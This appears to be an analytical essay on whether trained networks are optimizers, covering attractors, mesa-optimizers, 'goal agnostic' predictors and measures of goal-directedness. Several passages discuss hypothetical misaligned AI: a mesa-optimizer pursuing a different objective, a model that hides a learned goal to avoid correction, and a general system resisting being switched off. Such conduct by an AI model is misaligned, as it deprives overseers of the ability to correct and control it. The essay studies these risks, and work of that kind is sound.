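Training can restore the loss without restoring the network. In a maze problem from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), every door an agent meets during training is red. In a simplified version, a tiny network should output 1 for a door. It adds a weight a if the object is a door and a weight b if the object is red. Training contains only red doors, so the loss is (a + b − 1)².

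| | a | b | Loss | Output for a red door | Output for a blue door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disturbance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Just after adding 1 to b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After more training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The loss has the same slope for both weights, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount. The loss and the answer for red doors recover completely, but the weights do not, and the network now gives a different answer for a blue door. Training is robust if the target is a low loss, but not if it is the original weights or the original behaviour on every input.

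On nearly all of Ma and colleagues' faulty machines, a real network's weights also drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine while the loss stayed the same. One machine made no errors until step 450, when its weights began to drift quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, even though some made far more errors than others, so the errors seem to have started a divergence that training then enlarged.

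Distance between weights says little about behaviour, because swapping two neurons together with all their connections changes the weights but not the output. Researchers therefore also compare networks by the loss along the straight line between them. The *loss barrier* between weights θ and θ′ is the largest value, over mixing shares α from 0 to 1, of

L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′)

The loss (u² − 1)²/4 is 0 at the weights u = 1 and u = −1 and 0.25 at their midpoint, so the barrier between them is 0.25. Two networks with almost no barrier between them have *linear mode connectivity*.

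*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) used this measure to study the randomness in training. It trained two copies of a partly trained network on the data in different orders, then measured the barrier between the results. According to *Model Merging* (2026), a review of later work, standard image networks become stable early in training, and two copies made after that point end in the same connected low-loss region.

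In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed the randomness so that the two copies differed only by one deliberate disturbance. In small image networks, changing a single weight at the start produced a large barrier between the trained copies, although both performed about equally well. The same disturbances had much less effect after only 0.5% of the training time, and halfway through, only very large ones still produced a barrier. The basin of one particular low-loss region is therefore extremely narrow at first and widens during training. But if the target set is all low-loss weights, these disturbances never push the network out of the basin.

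More training does not always widen the basin of a single region. Kwok and colleagues also disturbed language models during fine-tuning. On two tasks, versions of the text model BERT had the largest barriers when fine-tuning started from the most heavily pretrained checkpoint. Longer pretraining could also make OLMo, a larger language model, less stable during fine-tuning on school mathematics.

Two networks with no barrier between them can still behave differently. In the door example, every mixture of the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) has zero loss, so there is no barrier between them. But one network outputs 1 for a blue door and the other outputs 0.

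In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the behaviour of Pythia models trained from different random weights and with the data in different orders. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, and the researchers measured the KL divergence between their predictions.

| Training steps | Differences between the models' predictions | What the models were learning |
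|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost unchanged | Very little: all tokens remain about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Shrink sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Grow sharply | To use the context |
| After 2,000 | Shrink slowly, mainly in larger models | To use the context better |

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were becoming less alike. The smallest models ended about as different from one another as they had started, and predictions of rare tokens differed more at the end than at the beginning. Larger models became similar again faster, so the results for small models may overstate how much today's largest models would differ.

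Some runs also end outside the usual range. *PolyPythias* (2025), which analyses 50 Pythia training runs, found highly consistent progress with a few outliers. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes, and *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that their final predictions differed from those of the other runs by much more than is normal. The spikes may have caused lasting damage, or something else may have caused both the spikes and the unusual predictions.

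Models with similar scores can still answer many questions differently. After fine-tuning on mathematics questions, the model from one of Ma and colleagues' faulty machines scored 37.19% and the one from the healthy machine scored 37.22%, but they disagreed on 35% of the questions. Changing the order of the training data on the healthy machine caused disagreement on 57% of them. Accuracy was so low that many answers were probably close to guesses, which a small change could alter.

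The differences matter most on inputs unlike the training data, because the loss does not measure how the network behaves on them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites several studies in which models that differed only in their random seed reached nearly equal accuracy but generalised differently to unfamiliar kinds of input. The target set of training therefore leaves much of the network's behaviour on such inputs undetermined.

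### Training a model repeatedly on its own output

Training can also be part of a larger loop, in which developers train each new model on text written by the previous one. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this loop strengthens a trait. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, a mystical tone or contempt for humanity, then fine-tuned each generation on the output of the one before. Another model scored the trait's strength from 1 to 100.

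The trait usually persisted or faded. When the training texts were free-form documents, it grew by at least 15 points in only 12 of 270 trials. Small changes in the setup also affected growth. When the training texts were chat answers, superstitious optimism grew if the first model had learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40, but with 26 initial examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. With larger training sets, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant, in some runs for 20 cycles.

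A trait whose score stays wherever the experimenter sets it is like the satellite's orbit, so persistence does not indicate an attractor. One could test for an attractor by starting the loop at different strengths of the same trait and checking whether the scores approach a common value. Fading is also ambiguous, because every cycle in these experiments began again from the original model and only text passed from one generation to the next. A return towards the original behaviour may come from this restart rather than from any tendency of training to undo a change.

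The result changed when each cycle continued from the previous weights. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. The latest model supplied the preferred answers, and the original model supplied the rejected ones. Traits grew reliably, sometimes levelling off at an extreme, and the model's sentences became short and repetitive. This growth mostly disappeared when training restarted in every cycle. Whether the loop preserves a trait or drives it to an extreme therefore depends on both the model and how developers set up the training.

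### From the process to its product

Even if training is an optimizing system, it does not follow that the trained network is one. As Farid points out, generating text never changes the weights. Once training stops, their update rule is new θ = θ. Every possible set of weights is then a fixed point, and none attracts its neighbours, so if someone alters a weight, it stays altered.

A finished network may still tolerate some damage. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) multiplied weights by random factors to imitate brain injury, and chose this method partly because performance declines gradually as the noise increases. The network tolerates some noise but doesn't recover, since nothing removes the noise. This tolerance is also limited. Altenbernd and colleagues cite work in which random bit flips seriously degraded the output of finished language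 models, and larger models were no more resilient. Gradient descent could have corrected many such errors during training. If developers keep training a model after its release, the larger system that includes the training program can still correct them.

Hubinger and colleagues use different terms for the training process and the network it produces. They define an *optimizer* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The learning algorithm is the *base optimizer*, because it searches through possible weights for a low loss. If the resulting network also runs such a search, it is a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word that they translate as "below". Its objective may differ from the base optimizer's. In their maze example, the agent might look for doors or for red things, and pursuing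 either one gives a perfect score as long as every door is red and nothing else is.

This definition, like the one Filan wanted and unlike Flint's, concerns the algorithm inside a system. The term "base optimizer" also depends on a division between an optimizer and what it optimizes, which Flint rejects. The two definitions classify only some systems the same way.

| System | Searches internally with an explicit objective? | Returns to its target after a disturbance? |
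|---|---|---|
| Computer training a network | Yes | Yes, if the target is a low loss |
| Growing tree | No | Yes |
| Program that scores 1,000 chess moves once and picks the best | Yes | Not in general |
| Bottle cap | No | No |

The chess program is a mesa-optimizer if a network learned to carry it out. Suppose it checks the moves in order and records the best one so far with its score. If someone replaces that record with a terrible move and an impossibly high score, no later move can beat it, so the program plays the terrible move. The program does not correct this error even though it searches. Some systems also recover from damage without searching, such as a tree that loses a branch.

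A trained network could still carry out an attracting process. Its state would be the residual stream or the text, not the weights, and only disturbing that state could reveal the process. Training sometimes creates such a process, as in looped transformers trained with a varying number of loops. But low loss on ordinary runs does not require one, since Networks A and B have the same loss and only A corrects a disturbance.

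## Why does convergence to an attractor not show preferences about the world?

Suppose an experimenter finds a looped language model that, for a given prompt, returns to the same fixed point after every push. The model is an optimizing system under Flint's definition, but concluding that it pursues a goal requires a further step that is not part of the definition. The two claims are easy to confuse because people often use "optimizer" for something that wants things.

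The target set of a forward pass is a set of final vectors or of next-token probabilities. A preference about the world ranks states of affairs outside the network, such as a warm room above a cold one. Connecting the two requires knowing what each token causes outside the network, such as whether a program prints it, sends it to a heater as a command, or discards it. An experimenter who disturbs the activations and watches them return is studying only the rule that updates the activations. The result would be the same however the tokens were used, even if nothing ever read them.

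A model's convergence on the word "on" doesn't show that the model prefers whatever "on" causes. By that reasoning, a pocket calculator that shows 4 for 2 + 2 would prefer whatever its owner does after seeing the 4.

On Flint's physical view of computation, activations are voltages in a chip, so every converging program brings about some state of the world, but that state is inside the computer. A system that cared about its own activations would also have a reason to act outside the computer, for instance by stopping people from editing its memory. Recovery between one layer and the next is not evidence that a system has such a reason.

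### Each can occur without the other

A ball in a valley converges without wanting anything, and Flint counts it as an optimizing system. He also accepted an example from the researcher Ramana Kumar, a galaxy with a large black hole added at its centre. He added that a black hole does not respond in any meaningful way to obstacles, so his definition is not yet a good definition of agency. A looped predictor also meets the definition without showing preferences about the world. Given the prompt about the capital of France, it settles on probabilities that favour "Paris", whether or not anyone sees the answer.

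Conversely, a policy can steer events without any attractor inside it. A chess network that picks each move in a single forward pass might be an example, but a simpler game is easier to follow. Two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program can play this perfectly by calculating the remainder when the number of stones is divided by 4. With 21 stones, the remainder is 1, so it takes 1 and leaves 20. If the opponent then takes 3, leaving 17, the program takes 1 and leaves 16. It keeps leaving multiples of 4 until it takes the last stone.

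The game recovers from interference. Suppose a bystander adds five stones to the pile of 16 and the opponent then takes two. The program faces 19, takes 3, and returns the pile to 16. The program can force a win unless the pile is a multiple of four on its turn, in which case it takes one stone and wins only if the opponent makes a mistake. The calculation inside the program is not robust in this way. If someone changes the remainder from 3 to 2 before the program moves, it takes 2. All the recovery comes from the loop through the pile, because the program bases each move on the number of stones actually there.

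Steering does not prove a preference either. Suppose the players agree that whoever takes the last stone now loses. The program still takes the remainder, so it takes the last stone and loses. To fix this, let r be 0 if the last stone wins and 1 if it loses, and have the program take the remainder of n − r, where n is the number of stones. This version changes its moves when their consequences change, and it still has no repeated step that could converge. Whether such a small program has a preference depends partly on how we define the word. But sensitivity to consequences, the part of preference that an experiment can detect, clearly does not require an inner attractor.

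### What the definition leaves out

Flint deliberately left intention out of his definition. He asks whether a tree can "really" be optimizing if it does not intend to grow, and answers that people expect a central mind with central intentions because they project their picture of themselves onto the world.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah examined the downsides of this choice by restating several standard arguments about AI risk in Flint's terms. He liked that the framework, unlike the idea of a mesa-optimizer, does not depend on internal search or an explicit objective. But he could not translate *intent alignment*, the property of an AI that is trying to do what its user wants. That idea requires a notion of motivation, which Flint's framework lacks, and Shah considered this a drawback.

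Flint agreed that it is very hard to say much about intentions from the outside. He suggested calling an AI intent-aligned if it would achieve the user's goal in a large set of benign environments, even if unlikely mistakes or competing attractors could defeat it. But he conceded that this misses the spirit of the idea, which is to look inside the AI and understand its goals. Shah strongly agreed, and added that he could lock puppies in cages but would not, so someone who judged him only by his behaviour could not tell that he was able to.

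Another reader objected to the use of target sets. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no final state to reach, because faster is always better, so the reader proposed replacing the target set with a ranking of states. Flint worried that every system would then count as an optimizing system, because one can always invent a ranking that a given system moves up. During the exchange he became more open to rankings, provided that they came with a measure of how tightly they constrain the system's behavior.

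Vanessa Kosoy, who also favoured rankings, thought the main omission was learning. Kosoy describes agency as optimization plus learning, so an agent can steer a whole class of possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. The program that takes the remainder of n − r is not an agent in this sense, because someone has to tell it r. An agent could start without knowing whether taking the last stone wins or loses, find out from the first few games, and play correctly from then on.

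Kosoy argued that without this requirement, a theory of optimization risk would have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions from those for AI risk. Kosoy also complained that Flint had named only trees, and no AI system, as optimizing without being an agent. A looped predictor that reliably converges would be such an AI system. But learning alone does not give a system preferences about the world, because a predictor can learn an unfamiliar writing style from the prompt and use it only to predict the next word.

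### Why an adjustable target is not yet a goal

Of Flint's three measures, retargetability comes closest to the ordinary idea of a goal. If a tiny change to a robot's memory makes it carry the vase to a different room just as reliably, it seems natural to say that the memory held the robot's goal. Flint remarks that such changes may point to a concept similar to an agent. A looped transformer with input injection is easy to retarget in this way. Replacing "France" with "Japan" in the prompt moves the fixed point, and the state converges to the new one.

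But the new target is still a set of activations. Editing a square-root program's formula so that it converges to √3 gives us no reason to think the program wants √3. An adjustable target shows that a system has a place where a goal could be stored, but not that the system chooses its outputs to achieve anything beyond them.

Flint leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is its environment. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) doubt that retargetability can settle this, because changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. For example, moving the walls of the building may also send the vase to a different room.

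Retargetability can be low even in a system with strong preferences. To challenge the idea that an optimizing part is always fragile, one reader imagined a well-built AI that keeps working when a server fails, and perhaps when its own code contains minor bugs. Flint agreed that a clean division into parts is a poor sign of whether a system contains something like an AI. The example also counts against using retargetability as a sign of preference, because if such an AI also repaired changes to its stored goal, no small edit would retarget it.

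### Are predictive models "goal agnostic"?

Large language models begin as predictors of text. In *FAQ*, a long set of questions and answers, the LessWrong user porby argues that good predictors can be *goal agnostic*. The name may suggest an optimizer that accepts any goal, but porby rejects that reading. The definition has two parts:

- A random sample of the system's behaviour has a "negligible" probability of being a dangerously capable optimizing process with preferences about the outside world that resist correction. By negligible, porby means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text.
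- The system "cannot be described as having unconditional preferences about external world states". The utility function that describes it best has "positive terms only for the conditional mapping of input to output".

The second part means that the system values giving the right output for each input, whatever the output then causes. A predictor that continues the record of a chess master's game will produce moves that tend to win. If it continues a game of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces, it will produce moves that give pieces away. Each prompt brings out something like a preference about the board, but none of these preferences is unconditional, because none holds across all prompts.

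porby expects ordinary training to produce this pattern. If a tendency to give pieces away leaked into normal chess games, the predictions there would get worse, and gradient descent would weaken the tendency wherever it did not belong. With text from millions of writers, hardly any preference could be present everywhere without making some prediction worse.

Training also discourages a model from manipulating the text to make its later predictions easier. Suppose that "big" and "large" are equally likely at some point in the training text, and that sentences with "big" are easier to continue. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 there, while one that gives "big" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20. Favoring "big" doesn't make later predictions easier, because the model's predictions don't change the training text. If developers rewarded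 a model for the number of correct predictions over a whole passage that it wrote itself, choosing words that are easier to continue from would increase its reward.

porby also raises many of the objections. One is that any system, even a single-minded one, fits some utility function over input-output pairs if the function has enough conditions. porby agrees but replies that the definition also requires that no description in terms of unconditional preferences fits. Another objection is that a model might learn a hidden goal and predict well only to avoid correction. porby considers this unlikely because training would penalise the goal until the model could hide it, but offers no proof.

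A more practical objection is that people use the characters a predictor plays, not the bare predictor. If a prompt turns a predictor into a ruthless planner, its output can do as much damage as a real planner's. porby agrees, and claims only that someone has to cause this, whereas a strong optimizer with a badly chosen goal is dangerous by default. Further training can also make a character permanent. porby suspected that the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude had acquired some "helpful assistant" values that no longer depended on the prompt. porby worried more about heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards, because many goals could earn the same reward and nobody would know which one the model had learned. The argument from prediction is therefore weaker for an agent trained with rewards for finishing long tasks.

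The attractor test cannot settle this dispute. Networks A and B give the same output for the same input, so they must be classified alike under porby's definition, which concerns that mapping. The attractor test separates them because A recovers from a push and B does not. A predictor may pass the test without having an unconditional preference about the world. A network that fails may still have such a preference, since a single calculation is enough to make its moves depend on their consequences.

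### Changing the consequences

A test for preferences has to vary the effects of a system's outputs. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe fails this test, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it goes right, its chance of finding the cheese is

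0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. If someone now puts the cheese on the right with probability only 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that moves for the sake of the cheese will start going left. It has to be able to learn about the change, for example over repeated trials. Otherwise, its failure to adapt would show only ignorance.

Kenton and colleagues add two checks. The first tests whether the mouse values something for its own sake by cutting the link between that thing and what it affects. When the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, its choices stop depending on how slippery the ice is, so it valued its position only as a means to finding cheese. The second check cuts the link between the mouse's choice and everything that choice affects. If the mouse's rule for choosing still responds to where the cheese is, that response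 cannot be for the sake of getting the cheese.

By this standard, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to changed consequences but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, generally does not. Language models are a less clear case, because they can receive information about a change through the prompt, without retraining.

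Now replace the thermostat with a looped language model whose prompt says that the room is cold and asks for "on" or "off". Its state is a single number x, and each loop computes

new x = x + 0.2(c − x)

The prompt sets c to 1. The log-odds of "on" over "off" are 4x, so at the fixed point, x = 1, the model answers "on" with probability 0.982. A program passes the answer to a heater. "On" heats the room to 20 °C and "off" leaves it at 10 °C, so the average temperature is 19.8 °C.

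Then an electrician swaps the wires, so that "on" leaves the room at 10 °C and "off" heats it to 20 °C. The prompt stays the same, the fixed point is still 1, each loop still shrinks an error by a fifth, and the model still answers "on" with probability 0.982. Only the room's temperature changes, to an average of 10.2 °C. An attractor test would give the same results before and after the swap.

This is not yet evidence against a preference for warmth, because nothing in the prompt indicated that the wires were swapped. The experimenter therefore adds a sentence explaining the swap and compares two models. In Model H, c depends only on the word "cold", while in Model K it also depends on the effect the answer will have.

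| Wiring | Does the prompt explain the swap? | Model H: fixed point and average temperature | Model K: fixed point and average temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No swap to explain | 1, 19.8 °C | 1, 19.8 °C |
| Swapped | No | 1, 10.2 °C | 1, 10.2 °C |
| Swapped | Yes | 1, 10.2 °C | −1, 19.8 °C |

Both models recover equally well from pushes to x in every row. They differ only in the last row, where their fixed points are in different positions but equally stable.

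Model K might still be reacting to the word "swapped" rather than to the effect on the room. The experimenter can check this by adding to the prompt that the heater is unplugged and that nothing will read the answer. If K still changes its answer whenever the prompt mentions swapped wires, it fails the second of Kenton and colleagues' checks.

Even a model that passes may have only a conditional preference in porby's sense. A predictor continuing a story about a competent heating engineer would also switch to "off". To find an unconditional preference, one would also have to vary the task and the character and see whether the answers still favour the same temperature.

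### Measuring goal-directedness

A yes-or-no test says little about degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. The score measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single choice among k actions, it is

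largest value over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/k)]

Here P_β is the behaviour of a hypothetical agent that picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it nearly always chooses the best action. Allowing every value of β avoids assuming that only perfect agents have goals.

In the paper's example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right. If it heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best β predicts that rate, with an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. The score is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect. For a predictor in pretraining, this includes the content of the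 text, which already exists and is not changed by the predictor's guesses.

A system can score high without achieving the outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because avoiding an outcome counts as being just as goal-directed as seeking it. The looped model with the heater scores 0.60 with respect to room temperature both under the normal wiring and after the swap, even though the room is cold after the swap. The score summarises behaviour in one environment, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

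The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher measures. If the choice of utility function is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. The measurement must include the effects of the text.

For systems that follow instructions, they advise including the instruction among the measured variables. Suppose a model is asked to warm the room half the time and to cool it the other half, and always complies. Its score with respect to temperature alone is 0, because no single preference about temperature predicts its choices better than a coin toss. Its score with respect to whether the temperature matches the request is 0.69. The scores quantify porby's distinction, because the model has a strong conditional preference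 about temperature but no unconditional one.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure only in a small grid world, where the score fell as the policy became more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal region, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal. Computing the score requires running different policies in the environment, which may be impractical for complex tasks.

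*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines goal-directedness as the willingness to use one's capabilities towards a goal. This definition addresses the problem behind Shah's remark about the puppies, because it distinguishes a model that lacks the skill for a task from one that has the skill and doesn't apply it. The study tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require combining several capabilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This is evidence about how fully models pursue a task they are given, not about whether they have preferences of their own that persist when the task changes.

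*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also disturbs the environment, making controlled changes after first checking an agent's capabilities. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required reaching an intermediate goal first. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, which suggests that it responded partly to appearances and not only to what its actions would achieve. The study also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to look for information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. Such probes can find a representation of a goal whether or not the activations converge.

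### Does motive matter for risk?

The argument from activations to states of the world applies to forward passes. If the system is instead an agent together with its environment, the configuration space contains files, machines and rooms, and the target set consists of states of the world. An agent that repairs a file each time a colleague restores the old version has a robust effect on the disk, whatever its motive.

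Shah's case for AI risk rests on effects of this kind. He argues that as AI systems become more general, people will use them for more economically valuable tasks, and the systems will withstand more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to switch them off. If a system's target is not what people wanted, the outcome is bad even if nothing in the system counts as a desire. Flint likewise focuses on optimizing systems because they could reshape the world. Kosoy's pandemic example partly supports this view, since bacteria harm people without any motive.

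Kosoy's reply that different risks need different solutions is still persuasive. An agent that acts for the sake of an outcome may respond to an obstacle before it arrives, whereas bacteria can't anticipate a planned quarantine. People can find out whether they can stop a particular agent by measuring how it responds when they try. Knowing which consequences its choices depend on helps them predict how it will respond to obstacles that nobody has tested.

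The two approaches agree more as the range of disturbances widens. Swapping the heater's wires and telling the model perturbs the combined system of model, heater and room. If the target set is a warm room, only Model K recovers from this perturbation. Flint's definition can therefore also distinguish the two models, provided that the experimenter disturbs the wiring and not only the activations.
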